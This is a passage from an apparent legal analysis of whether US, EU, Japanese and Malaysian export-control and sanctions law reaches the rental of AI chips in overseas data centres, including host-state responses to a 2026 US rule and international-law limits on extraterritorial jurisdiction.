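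The download is the only regular part of the service to which Malaysian export law might apply. The definition of technology requires information "for" the design or production of another item, and a general language model does not obviously meet it. A model that the subsidiary had trained specifically to design missile parts would come much closer to doing so.

A provider that knew its customer was working on such weapons would face another risk, because the bill forbids anyone to provide technical assistance "intended for use in connection with a restricted activity". An engineer who helped the customer adjust its training run could break this rule. It is less clear that supplying the machines would break it, because the bill's examples of technical assistance are instructions, skills, training and consulting. A prosecutor could argue that the list is not exhaustive.

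For an ordinary commercial project, the provider can rent out all 1,000 H100s without a Malaysian export permit, though it could still need a US licence for the chips.

### How host governments answered the November rule

The governments of Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia responded to the US rule within days, and none of their reported statements rejected the American claim to regulate the chips. They had recently come under pressure over the Singapore company Megaspeed, which denies allegations that it diverted Nvidia chips to China.

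Two Singapore ministries issued a joint statement hours after the announcement on 16 November. The ministries were talking to affected companies and US authorities about the rule's scope, and exploring how Singapore companies could keep "trusted access" to chips (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Access is urgent for Singapore's own cloud companies because the exemption is for American-headquartered recipients. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, repeated the aim of trusted access the next day (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*).

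The ministries wrote that Singapore does "not condone" companies that use their association with it to violate other countries' laws, including export controls, but they promised action against "those who flout our laws". A breach of US export law is not automatically an offence in Singapore, so the police there need an offence under Singapore law. Their wider investigation, which includes Megaspeed, concerns possible false declarations in the purchase of servers.

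Singapore's home affairs ministry, for its part, complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving the American server supplier Super Micro. Each country needs the other's help, because Singapore can question people and search offices on its territory, while much of the evidence about an American supplier is likely to be in the United States.

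Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply with US rules on AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He called the chips strategic assets and thought the rules would give investors clear direction. He also said Malaysia had received no evidence that data centre tenants had reexported chips in breach of US rules, and he wanted to see names and shipping documents before accusing anyone.

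The Malaysian government asked Washington to clarify the licence requirements and the rules on providing data centre services to third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once it had an official answer. For the Japanese provider, the rules on third parties matter most, because its whole business is renting machines to others.

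On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist. In response, Malaysia's trade ministry had its investment agency tell operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services (Mustaffa, 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*). This instruction went much further than Malaysian export law because it covered services and applied even if nothing left the country.

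The notice may not be legally binding, and CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) describes it as advice. An operator still has good reason to follow it, because it came from the agency that handles approvals for new investment. Malaysia also adopted the American list in full while it was still investigating Megaspeed's local unit. If the United States blacklisted the Shanghai group in the example, the Japanese provider could expect similar advice.

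Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country was prepared for the rule and would look more closely at data centres, because it did not want to become a hub for sending chips on to China. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effects. Ang (2026) reports both responses in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*.

### The threat to countries that tolerate evasion

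The governments had reason to be polite, because BIS had threatened in the rule to penalise countries that "tolerate evasion".

Import restrictions would be the broadest penalty, since they could hurt Malaysian companies that have never bought an AI chip, such as furniture makers. A lower status in the US export control system could make it harder for the country's companies to obtain other American technology. The threat of new licence requirements for chips is weaker for Malaysia, which already faces one, than for a country that faces none. BIS could still make Malaysia's position worse by ending the exemption for American-headquartered companies there, although it has not threatened to do so. It could also blacklist individual foreign companies, as it did with Megaspeed and its affiliates a week later.

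BIS did not define toleration in the rule's introduction. A country might tolerate evasion by ignoring known smuggling, by failing to investigate, or by having no law against the conduct. The last meaning would count against Malaysia, because its export law lets the Japanese provider rent chips to a Shanghai group without a permit. A host state that wants to be safe may therefore have to help enforce a prohibition that is not in its own law.

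The vagueness helps Washington in one way, because a government that is unsure what is allowed may be extra cautious. But it also gives host states poor guidance. Malaysia could spend heavily on catching smugglers and then learn that BIS was mainly worried about rentals.

### What a host state can do that others can't

The power to inspect has already proved useful in Indonesia, where officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary this year as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. Investigators in Washington could read the shipping records but couldn't search the office themselves. The Indonesian officials found empty server racks, which suggested, as Ang reports, that nobody had installed the chips there.

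An inspection works best against smuggling. If a building should hold 1,000 H100s and 400 are missing, an inspector can find that out by counting. Counting can't identify who is using the chips, because a rack rented to a Shanghai AI company looks the same as one rented to a Malaysian bank. To tell them apart, the inspector would need contracts, payment records and data on who used which machines.

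Malaysia's 2010 bill lets officers search without a warrant, access computerised data and intercept communications. But these powers are for enforcing the Strategic Trade Act, which an ordinary cloud rental does not break. Officials would need another legal basis to check cloud customers routinely.

On 12 November, before the US rule appeared, Johari said that Malaysia might pass a law to monitor data centre operations, including their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law could require the Japanese provider to keep customer records and report large rentals. It would not have to classify the rental as an export, because Malaysia has jurisdiction over businesses in its territory. It could apply to both American and Chinese operators, and to chips outside US jurisdiction.

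Land and electricity give the host state further leverage. Mustaffa reports that Malaysia's 117 data centres, some still under construction, have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. A developer cannot run a large data centre without a grid connection, and it cannot move the building if the government refuses to connect it. Malaysia could approve the connection on condition that the operator identifies its customers and admits inspectors.

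The host state has the most leverage before construction begins. Once the centre is running, the government could threaten to cut the power, but cutting it would also shut down every other tenant, including innocent hospitals and banks. A condition in the original permit is more precise, and the operator can account for its cost before investing.

### The host state's commercial interest

A government with the power to close a data centre may have a strong interest in keeping it open. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion across 86 projects. The sector has attracted nearly US$100 billion since 2021. This investment gives the government a reason not to look closely at who rents the machines.

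But the same interest now also favours enforcement, because the data centres need American chips. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to bankers, about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian projects had stalled by 13 November, three days before the rule was announced. A property consultant in Johor, the main data centre region, told Mustaffa that projects heavily dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to find money.

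The size of the loss is uncertain. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project estimated that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in South-east Asia "may not happen", because some operators had reserved half of their electricity for Chinese clients. He spoke anonymously and gave no figures for the region, so his estimate is better evidence of the mood in the industry than of how much capacity will be lost.

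Malaysia would lose business by turning Chinese customers away, but it could lose more by defying the United States, since even a data centre with no Chinese customers needs new chips. The United States was also Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion across all sectors, compared with roughly RM38 billion from China. Malaysia told operators to comply, which fits these figures.

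It is less certain how hard Malaysia will work to enforce the rule. It would pay for the inspectors and lose the tenants, while the United States would get most of the security benefit. Malaysia has a strong incentive to do enough to keep receiving chips, but a much weaker one to search for Chinese customers whom Washington has not noticed.

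## When does a provider carry its home state's law abroad?

A state may regulate its own nationals and companies wherever they act, a power lawyers call nationality jurisdiction. Japan could therefore forbid the Japanese provider in the example service to rent its H100s in Malaysia to certain customers, even if Malaysia had no objection. Japan could enforce this by fining the company or prosecuting its directors in Tokyo, without sending officials into the Malaysian data centre.

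A home state's ban on its own providers can cover a service that takes place entirely abroad, because the duty falls on the provider. Like a host state's rules, the ban doesn't have to depend on the chips' origin or movement. But a customer can avoid it by renting from a company of another nationality.

The United States, the EU and Japan all have laws that apply to their companies abroad, but none of them has used a provider's nationality alone to stop it from renting AI chips to ordinary Chinese companies.

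### The US rule on support by US persons

The EAR mostly regulate items, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities of U.S. and foreign persons subject to the EAR* also covers certain activities of US persons, "wherever located". Section 744.6 forbids US persons to "support" a short list of end uses and end users without a BIS licence, even if US export rules do not cover the equipment involved.

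US persons include American citizens, permanent residents and protected individuals such as refugees, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration*. They also include companies incorporated in the United States and their overseas branches. Anyone physically in the country counts too, so a Japanese engineer is a US person during a week's visit to Seattle.

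The text in force in August 2026, published in the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, covers support for:

- nuclear explosive devices, except in or by certain listed countries;
- missiles in or by certain countries, including China;
- chemical or biological weapons anywhere, and whole plants for making certain chemical-weapon ingredients in most countries;
- military intelligence in or for China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and the countries under the strictest US controls, such as Iran and North Korea.

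Support includes performing any service "you know may assist or benefit" one of these. That is broader than the wording in BIS's 2009 letter on cloud computing, which referred to services that would directly assist a weapons programme. BIS spelled out what support means in March 2021, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Don't forget expansion under US export controls of restrictions on US persons* (2024) explains, and added military intelligence to the list at the same time.

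The rule's present wording covers a cloud rental. An American cloud company that rents H100s in Malaysia to an intelligence unit of the Chinese armed forces needs a licence if it knows who the customer is, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. The requirement applies even if the company doesn't know which program the unit is running, because the rule covers the end user as well as the end use.

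The rule does not apply if the customer is a Shanghai company training a shopping assistant. It also does not clearly apply to the ordinary Chinese army, since the only military users it lists are in military intelligence. In July 2024, BIS proposed extending the rule to other military users, but the August 2026 text does not include that change.

Under the rule, an American company's branch in Kuala Lumpur is a US person because it is part of the company, but a subsidiary incorporated in Malaysia is a separate company and is not a US person, even if the American parent owns all of it.

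The parent is still responsible for its own part in the service. If its staff in Seattle approve the contract or run the login system, they are performing a service that may benefit the customer. To stay outside the rule, the subsidiary would have to run the rental without help from its parent or any American employee. A large cloud company would probably find that difficult, because its data centres share software and support staff.

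An American engineer who works for the Japanese provider is also a US person. The engineer needs a licence to keep machines running for a customer they know to be a Chinese military-intelligence body, although the employer does not need one under this rule. The provider could give the work to a Japanese colleague, so the rule puts the engineer at legal risk without necessarily stopping the service.

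Section 744.6 has an exclusion for Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, including Japan, but it would not help this engineer. The exclusion applies only to a separate control on helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. When BIS introduced that control in October 2022, the Dutch toolmaker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. BIS added the exclusion a year later. A rule on persons can thus disrupt a foreign company when its American staff are hard to replace.

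### US sanctions on cloud services

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most American sanctions. These sanctions cover services directly, so nobody has to decide whether renting out a chip counts as exporting it.

Some sanctions apply to places. Under the embargoes on Iran, Cuba and North Korea, a US person generally may not provide cloud services to customers there without authorisation from OFAC. OFAC has authorised some services, such as those that help Iranians communicate over the internet. Other sanctions apply to blocked persons, the individuals and organisations with whom US persons may not deal in any country. A company is also blocked if blocked persons own half or more of it.

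In April 2023, Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC about $3 million to settle 1,339 apparent violations of US sanctions by itself and its subsidiaries in Ireland and Russia. The companies had supplied software and services to blocked persons and to users in Cuba, Iran, Syria and Crimea. Many sales went through resellers, and Microsoft often lacked full information about the final customer. OFAC could still penalize Microsoft because it can impose civil fines without proving that a company knew it was breaking the rules. Under section 744.6, by contrast, liability for support depends on knowledge.

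The sanctions on Iran and Cuba also cover foreign companies that US persons own or control. An American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary, although not a US person under section 744.6, is therefore barred from serving a customer in Tehran. Most other sanctions programmes do not cover the subsidiary, but its American parent may not approve or assist a transaction that the parent could not carry out itself.

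China is not under a comprehensive US embargo, so the sanctions would matter in the example only if OFAC blocked the Shanghai group. An American provider would then be unable to rent it any servers, regardless of who made the chips. BIS's Entity List is narrower because it restricts the supply of items and does not by itself forbid services.

Section 744.6 also determines which American agency is responsible. Under the eCFR text, a US person does not need a BIS licence for support that another federal department already regulates, including under Treasury sanctions. A BIS licence also does not permit anything that another law forbids.

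In June 2024, OFAC also barred US persons from supplying people in Russia with cloud services for certain business-management and industrial-design software. The ban did not list raw computing power, which the EU restricted in 2025.

### The EU's ban on computing services for Russia

The EU comes closest to directly controlling the rental of AI chips. Its 19th package of sanctions over the war in Ukraine, adopted in October 2025, amended Article 5n of Regulation 833/2014. Since 25 November 2025, the article has barred providers from selling high-performance computing to the Russian government or Russian entities. This includes "access to graphic processing unit-accelerated computing", according to Mondaq's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia*. The H100 is a graphics processing unit. Baker McKenzie's *EU Issues New FAQ Guidance on Nord Stream Transaction Ban* places the ban in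 Article 5n(1)(h).

The package also bans artificial intelligence services. Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Sanctions Update* explains that, under European Commission guidance from January 2026, the ban covers hosted AI models as well as platforms for training, adapting or running them. A European company therefore may not sell a Moscow bank access to a language model over the internet. The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, which is limited to raw infrastructure, would not cover that service.

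According to Ashurst, a separate provision requires EU persons to get authorisation from their national authority before they provide any service to the Russian government.

The EU's computing ban does not depend on where a chip is, who designed it or whether it has moved. It also has no numerical threshold like BIS's 12 million TPP. If a German provider rented 100 H100s in Malaysia to a Moscow company, the EU ban would apply even though the total, about 1.6 million TPP, would be far too little to trigger the American data-centre control. It is less clear how small a rental could be and still count as "high-performance". Squire Patton Boggs summarise the guidance as confirming a ban on large-scale capacity, but the reference to graphics processors has no stated minimum.

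Outside the EU's territory, Article 13 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2014) applies the sanctions to:

- nationals of member states;
- companies incorporated under a member state's law;
- any other company, for business it does wholly or partly in the EU.

The German provider falls in the second group, so its Malaysian data centre makes no difference. The Japanese provider could rent the same machines to the Moscow company without breaching EU law, unless it did part of the business in the EU, for example by running some of the work on servers in Frankfurt. EU law would still bind a French engineer on the Japanese provider's staff personally, much like an American under section 744.6.

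If the German provider ran the data centre through a subsidiary incorporated in Malaysia, Article 13 would not cover the subsidiary's business outside the EU. The German parent would have a weaker duty under Article 8a, which requires it to make its "best efforts" to ensure that companies it owns or controls abroad do not undermine the sanctions. The extent of that duty depends on what is feasible for the parent. A parent that owns the whole subsidiary and runs its booking system would struggle to argue that it could not refuse a customer.

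Customers can avoid the ban more easily than providers can. The European Commission's *Provision of Services* (2026) describes the recipients as the Russian government and organisations "established in Russia". A Moscow company's Dubai subsidiary is established in Dubai, so a provider may be able to serve it as long as the parent does not indirectly receive the computing power. BIS's headquarters test would cover the subsidiary without tracing who benefits.

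In the survey by Hawkins and colleagues, at most 33 of 132 AI hubs, or a quarter, were in the EU or run by European companies, which gives a rough idea of the ban's reach. The ban covers a somewhat higher share if American companies run hubs outside the EU through European subsidiaries. Russian customers can still look for computing power in countries with no such ban.

The EU could write a similar rule for China, but sanctions need the agreement of every member state. Even on Russia, governments took weeks to negotiate a 21st package and weakened it before agreeing in July 2026 (The Moscow Times, *EU Agrees 21st Sanctions Package Against Russia*, 2026). A ban that made European companies lose their Chinese customers would probably be even harder to agree on.

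### When a provider has more than one home

A company can be incorporated in one state, have its headquarters in a second and belong to owners in a third. Suppose an American cloud company based in Seattle sets up a subsidiary in Dublin that runs a data centre in Malaysia. Several laws would classify that subsidiary differently.

| Rule | What decides for a company | Does it cover the Irish subsidiary in Malaysia? |
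|---|---|---|
| US-persons rule, section 744.6 | Incorporation in the United States | No, but it covers the parent and any American staff |
| US sanctions on Iran and Cuba | Incorporation in the United States, or ownership or control by a US person | Yes |
| EU computing ban on Russia | Incorporation in a member state, or business in the EU | Yes |

The same subsidiary counts as American for the exemption from the five-country licence in BIS's November rule, while remaining foreign under the US-persons rule.

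A cloud company can change some of these answers by reorganising. If the Seattle parent gave the data centre to a Malaysian subsidiary instead, the EU ban would usually stop applying, even though the machines and customers stayed the same. The American sanctions on Iran and Cuba would still apply, because the parent would still own the business.

The exclusion in section 744.6 for Americans at allied companies depends on both the employer's headquarters and its ownership. The employer must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed country, and a company headquartered in China must not own a majority of it. Americans at a chip company with its head office in Tokyo would not qualify if a group headquartered in Shanghai held 60 per cent of its shares.

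### Japanese law and the example service

Article 5 of Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act expressly applies the Act to what a company's representatives and employees do abroad in the course of its business, if the company has its principal office in Japan. The Japanese provider in the example meets this condition, so the Act applies to its staff when they run the Malaysian data centre, whatever their nationality.

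That gives Japan jurisdiction over the provider, but the Act must also contain a rule that covers the rental. Its controls on technology do not cover a login alone. Article 25 also applies to certain sales, leases and gifts of goods that move between two foreign countries, but the chips do not move when the provider rents them to the Singapore subsidiary. The provider's earlier purchase of the chips for shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia did involve such a movement, but Article 25 generally covers dual-use goods only when there is a link to weapons.

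So the provider does not need a Japanese permit for an ordinary commercial rental. If the provider had put the chips in a separate Malaysian company, Article 5 would cover that company's staff only when they acted for the Japanese parent.

Japan could go further without changing the principle behind its law. The Act already lets the government impose sanctions by requiring permission for services to foreigners, and Japan has used this power to restrict accounting and engineering services to Russia. The government could probably restrict computing services in the same way, and the restriction would apply to the 1,000 H100s even though they are in Malaysia.

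### From the location of data to control over it

American law on stored data has already shifted its focus from where the data is held to who controls it. In December 2013 a US judge issued a warrant for the contents of an email account in a drug investigation. Microsoft kept the emails in Dublin. Its staff could retrieve them from the United States, but the company refused to hand them over, arguing that an American warrant did not reach data in Ireland.

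The government replied that the order was domestic because Microsoft would disclose the emails in the United States. A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. It held that the 1986 Stored Communications Act was mainly meant to protect users' privacy, and that the intrusion would take place where Microsoft accessed the data, in Ireland.

In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. The Court then dismissed the dispute as moot. The Act applies to any provider subject to US jurisdiction, including some foreign ones. It also allows agreements between governments that could be a model for sharing jurisdiction over chips.

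An American cloud company can close a customer's account in Malaysia from Seattle, just as it could retrieve an email stored in Dublin. Congress could make such companies responsible for every chip they control. The Remote Access Security Act would not do so, because whether either version of the bill applies still depends on the hardware.

Microsoft could give investigators in the United States a copy of an email while the original stayed in Dublin. A provider can't comply with a ban on a training run in Malaysia by handing over a copy. It has to refuse or stop the run, which affects a business that Malaysia hosts and may want to keep.

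A provider also needs different information to comply with an export control than to comply with a warrant. A warrant names an account and has a judge's approval, while an export control can depend on who owns the customer and what the customer plans to do. The provider may not know these things even if it has complete control over the chip.

A control test would also give the United States little authority over the Japanese provider, unless American courts had jurisdiction over the company for some other reason. BIS can already regulate that provider's H100s because of how they were made. The test would add more where an American company rents out chips that fall outside the EAR, or chips that were in place before BIS introduced its rules and are still used the same way.

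## Does international law allow a state to regulate chips abroad?

BIS claims authority over the H100s in Malaysia because a factory in Taiwan used US technology to make them. Even if that claim is sound under US law, Malaysia or Japan could object that the United States has no right to regulate a Japanese company's business in Malaysia. The objection would rest on customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding.

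Scholars disagree about whether the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) breaks international law. National security is the best argument in its favour. The November rule on cloud customers is easier to defend for new shipments than for chips already in a data centre.

### The accepted bases of jurisdiction

A state needs a "genuine connection" with the people, property or conduct it regulates abroad. States have come to accept several kinds of connection, which lawyers call bases of jurisdiction:

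- Territory covers what happens inside a state's borders. It also covers an act that begins abroad and ends at home, as when somebody shoots across a border and kills a person on the other side.
- Effects cover foreign conduct that has a direct, substantial and foreseeable economic effect on the regulating state. US courts developed this basis in antitrust cases, and it remains controversial outside that field.
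- Nationality covers a state's citizens and companies wherever they act.
- The protective principle covers foreigners' conduct abroad that threatens a state's security or another vital interest. Spying and counterfeiting the state's currency are the usual examples.

Two further bases, for crimes against a state's nationals and for universal crimes such as piracy, have no bearing on chip rentals.

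Territory gives the United States authority over a chip that leaves an American warehouse, and over design files that Nvidia sends from California to Taiwan. It doesn't cover the finished chip's shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia, which takes place entirely abroad. Nationality gives the United States authority over an American cloud company that rents out the chips, but not over the Japanese provider. BIS's headquarters test doesn't supply the missing connection to the United States, because the customer's Shanghai parent connects the service to China.

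Effects on the United States are also a weak basis for jurisdiction. If the Shanghai group trains a model in Malaysia, any harm to the United States depends on what the model can do, who obtains it and how they use it, so the effect is hard to call direct.

The remaining possible basis for jurisdiction is the protective principle. The stated aim of BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is to restrict China's access to technology that could modernise its military and so threaten US security. Voetelink's *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (2023) rejects nationality as a basis for the FDPR and concludes that the protective principle can, in general, justify it.

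### Making a rule and enforcing it

A state's power to make rules for conduct abroad is separate from its power to enforce them there. Voetelink (2022) explains in *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation* that a state may not enforce its law on another state's territory without that state's consent. This limit applies even if the US Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) itself is lawful.

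The United States can still act at home by refusing to license the Japanese provider's next order of chips or by stopping American companies from dealing with it. Dodge (2023), in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, cites the legal scholars Tom Ruys and Cedric Ryngaert, who argue that most such measures only deny privileges. International law gives a foreign company no right to buy from the United States or use its banks.

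A fine is harder to justify, because the United States is punishing a foreigner for conduct abroad. *Out of Control* describes BIS's case against Seagate, a hard-drive maker incorporated in Ireland, which used machines in Singapore to make ordinary hard drives and sold them to Huawei. The drives needed no special control, but US technology had gone into the machines. BIS had jurisdiction under its own rule, though the link to the United States was remote.

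BIS has threatened cloud providers that miss the February deadline with "future export restrictions". Such restrictions would be easier to justify under international law than a fine for the rental.

### The Soviet pipeline dispute

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union planned a 3,000-mile pipeline to carry natural gas to Western Europe. The pipeline relied partly on European equipment that incorporated American parts or technology. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned US companies from supplying pipeline equipment to the Soviet Union, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982).

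The December ban also covered reexports. *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo* (Cogswell, 1984) gives the example of a European gas turbine containing General Electric rotors and blades, which the turbine's maker could no longer send to the Soviet Union. The US government had often used such controls.

The next step was new. On 18 June 1982, after the allies had failed to agree on a common policy towards trade with the Soviet Union, Reagan extended the ban to two more groups:

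- foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, even if their equipment contained nothing American;
- foreign companies that made equipment using US technical data, if for instance they paid royalties to an American company or had promised to follow US export rules.

The second extension revised an earlier version of today's FDPR. Both extensions applied to existing contracts, so a manufacturer with a half-built turbine had to choose between breaking US law and paying damages to its Soviet customer.

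On 12 August 1982 the European Communities, the predecessor of the EU, sent Washington a legal protest, *Comments on the U.S. Regulations*, which rejected each possible basis for U.S. jurisdiction. They argued that the United States could not rely on territory, because the conduct took place in Europe. They argued that it could not rely on nationality either, because in the Barcelona Traction case of 1970 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) had used a company's place of incorporation and registered office to determine its nationality, and had not found other tests to be generally accepted.

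The lawyers also rejected the idea that American equipment kept its nationality abroad. "Goods and technology do not have any nationality", they wrote, and they knew of no rule that let a state regulate people who held such goods abroad. They cited court decisions from Hong Kong and Antwerp in support.

Many European companies had signed contracts promising to obey US export law. The European Communities argued that a private promise could not give a state jurisdiction, and that a company could not waive its own government's right to object.

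The European Community argued that the US government had not invoked the protective principle, which concerns a state's security, because Reagan had used the foreign-policy section of the US export statute rather than the national-security section. It also argued that European sales to the Soviet Union had no direct and substantial effect inside the United States.

The Communities also pointed out that American law forbade US companies to join certain foreign boycotts. Washington was therefore asking Europe to accept something it would not accept itself. Cogswell adds that, awkwardly for Washington, the US Supreme Court held in the same month as Reagan's extension that a Japanese company's US subsidiary was American because it was incorporated there.

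Britain and France ordered their companies to ignore the ban. The British government used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, a blocking statute that Parliament had passed mainly in response to American antitrust cases. The U.S. government put pressure on the companies through orders concerning the denial of export privileges to subsidiaries in France, Italy, West Germany and Britain (U.S. Department of Commerce, *International Trade Administration, Department of Commerce Orders to U.S. Foreign Subsidiaries*, 1982).

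Reagan lifted the pipeline controls on 13 November 1982, after the allies reached an agreement on trade with the Soviet Union. His government did not concede that the controls had been illegal. Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, later described the dispute as a conflict between foreign policies that needed a diplomatic solution.

The United States also had practical reasons to retreat. A House committee estimated that American companies had lost more than $850 million in exports and at least 25,000 jobs because of the controls. The committee wanted to stop presidents from applying foreign-policy controls abroad without a new law, but the Senate committee's bill contained no such limit. The dispute shows that allies can make an extraterritorial control too damaging to keep. It is weaker evidence of what international law allowed, because the United States withdrew the controls but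 still claimed the right to impose them.

### What the Dutch and French courts decided

Only one recorded court case tested the pipeline rules, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982). Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, argued that the US ban excused it from delivering an order. On 17 September 1982 a court in The Hague told it to perform the contract. The court found that nationality did not appear to justify the American claim over a Dutch company. It also considered the protective principle and the effects doctrine, but neither led it to release Sensor from the contract.

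A French court had faced a similar problem in 1965. The truck maker Berliet ordered trailers from Fruehauf-France, a French company with American majority shareholders, and intended to export them to China. US authorities began investigating the deal, as Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy* recounts. The American parent wanted the French company to cancel, but the courts put a temporary administrator in charge so that it could deliver. The judges relied on French company law and the interests of the business, so the case is weak evidence about the limits of international law, but it shows that a parent can lose control of a foreign subsidiary when it tries to pass on its own government's orders.

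Both judgments concerned companies with American owners. The US claim over the H100s in Malaysia is based on how the chips were made, so neither judgment settles that claim. The judgments would be more useful to a Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company if the United States tried to regulate it solely because of who owned it.

### Can security justify the chip rules?

BIS rules now consistently cite national security, perhaps as a lesson from 1982. Voetelink (2023) finds the FDPR lawful in principle on national security grounds, but acknowledges that the rules on advanced chips for China are a difficult case. Developing AI is very different from spying or counterfeiting. But China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to turn civilian technology to military use, so a commercial chip may strengthen the Chinese army.

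*Out of Control* defends the versions of the FDPR that cover only listed products, including the advanced-computing version, arguing that a state should have wide discretion to decide which products are dangerous. It argues that the Entity List versions probably break international law, since they can bar a European carmaker from selling an ordinary sedan to a listed company.

Dodge is more sceptical about the chip rules as a whole and finds that none of the traditional bases of jurisdiction, including the protective principle, supports the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). Those bases are only accepted examples of a genuine connection, so other connections could also qualify, but Dodge doubts that the origin of technology is one of them. Nagel (2023), in *Unilateral Extraterritorial Sanctions*, reaches a similar conclusion about sanctions. US sanctions often have an even weaker link to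 US territory than the chip rules do.

Much of this disagreement is about how far the protective principle extends. If it covers only acts like espionage, it doesn't justify the chip rules. If it covers anything a government honestly considers a serious threat, it probably does, but other states could then use the same argument to justify very broad laws of their own.

The American Law Institute's summary of US foreign relations law, which *Out of Control* quotes, doesn't limit the protective principle to a fixed list of acts, but it requires conduct "directed against the security of the state". Spying plainly meets that description, but the Japanese provider is selling computing time, and its customer may be training a shopping assistant. The principle therefore supports a ban on serving a Chinese missile laboratory much better than a ban on serving every large company headquartered in China.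 To justify the broader ban, BIS would have to argue that it can't tell the two apart in time, or that the army will eventually get whatever the company develops.

A state must also make its security claim in good faith. In a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel accepted that each state generally defines its own essential security interests, but not that it may relabel a trade interest as a security interest. Critics of the United States can cite its conduct in late 2025, when BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed companies, then suspended the extension in return for Chinese concessions on rare earth exports.

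BIS's January 2026 terms for selling H200s to China raise the same doubt. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number of chips sold for use in the United States, and production for China may not displace production for American customers. BIS could say that a secure domestic supply is a security interest. But if H200s can go to China on those terms, with their users screened, it is harder to call the rental of a slightly older chip in Malaysia a threat to vital interests.

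### Access, consent and silence

One argument supporters of the FDPR make, which doesn't depend on the protective principle, is that the United States may attach conditions to its own technology. They reason that no state has to sell chip designs or factory machines to foreigners, so the United States may require buyers not to use them to supply China.

That holds for a factory that wants more American machines, but less well further down the supply chain. The Korean factory that makes the Tokyo company's chip may have accepted conditions when it bought its equipment, but the Tokyo company and a cloud provider in Malaysia bought nothing from the United States. Even Voetelink, who defends the FDPR, calls its connection with the United States the thinnest imaginable.

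The original FDPR of 1959 was closer to a conditional sale than the advanced-computing version is. In its later form, the original rule applied when US technology was sensitive enough to require a written assurance from the recipient about where the technology would go. The advanced-computing version applies without any such assurance.

A related argument is that buyers of American goods consent to US export rules, since they often sign end-use certificates or contracts that oblige them to follow those rules. Voetelink's 2022 chapter suggests that allies seldom object to US controls on reexports because the buyers have agreed to them. It also acknowledges that this consent may be forced, because many foreign customers depend on American suppliers.

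A company that signs a promise to follow US export law gives the seller, and perhaps the US government, a claim against it, which explains why companies comply. The promise doesn't give the United States jurisdiction over anyone who hasn't consented, such as a later buyer who signed nothing. The objection of 1982 also still stands, because a company can't waive its government's rights. If the Japanese provider promised Nvidia that it would follow US export law, that promise didn't commit Japan or Malaysia to anything.

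The argument from state practice is stronger. Customary law develops through what states do and what other states accept. Dodge contrasts the chip controls of October 2022 with the controls that the United States withdrew in 1982 after European allies protested. China protested against the chip controls, but Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands did not, even though their companies make the chips and much of the equipment. If the states with the most to lose accept a rule, its opponents have trouble showing that it violates their sovereignty.

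But silence may have other causes. A government may share the American aim without accepting an American right to regulate foreign companies, or it may fear losing access to chips. Voetelink warns that observers can easily mistake a lack of criticism for acquiescence. The practice Dodge describes also dates from when the advanced-computing rule was aimed at China. BIS has since extended the rule to every destination, and silence about the narrower version is weak evidence that states accept the current one.

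Older state practice weighs against allowing such regulation. Britain and eleven other states formally objected to American laws with extraterritorial effect in 1961, two decades before the pipeline dispute of 1982. They complained, as states did again in that dispute, that such laws replace a state's own policy with a foreign one. A Japanese company that refuses a Chinese customer because of a BIS rule is carrying out American trade policy, whether or not Japan has chosen the same policy.

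No court is likely to settle this question soon. The United States withdrew its general consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction after Nicaragua sued it, so the court could hear such a case only if the United States agreed. A state could complain to the WTO, but the losing side could keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it, because the WTO's appeals body has no judges. The United States has blocked their appointment.

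International law could still matter in US courts, which have a long-standing rule of reading ambiguous statutes in a way that avoids breaching it. *Out of Control* uses this rule to argue for a narrower reading of the Export Control Reform Act, which covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Congress could defeat the argument by writing the wider power into the statute.

### When only the user has changed

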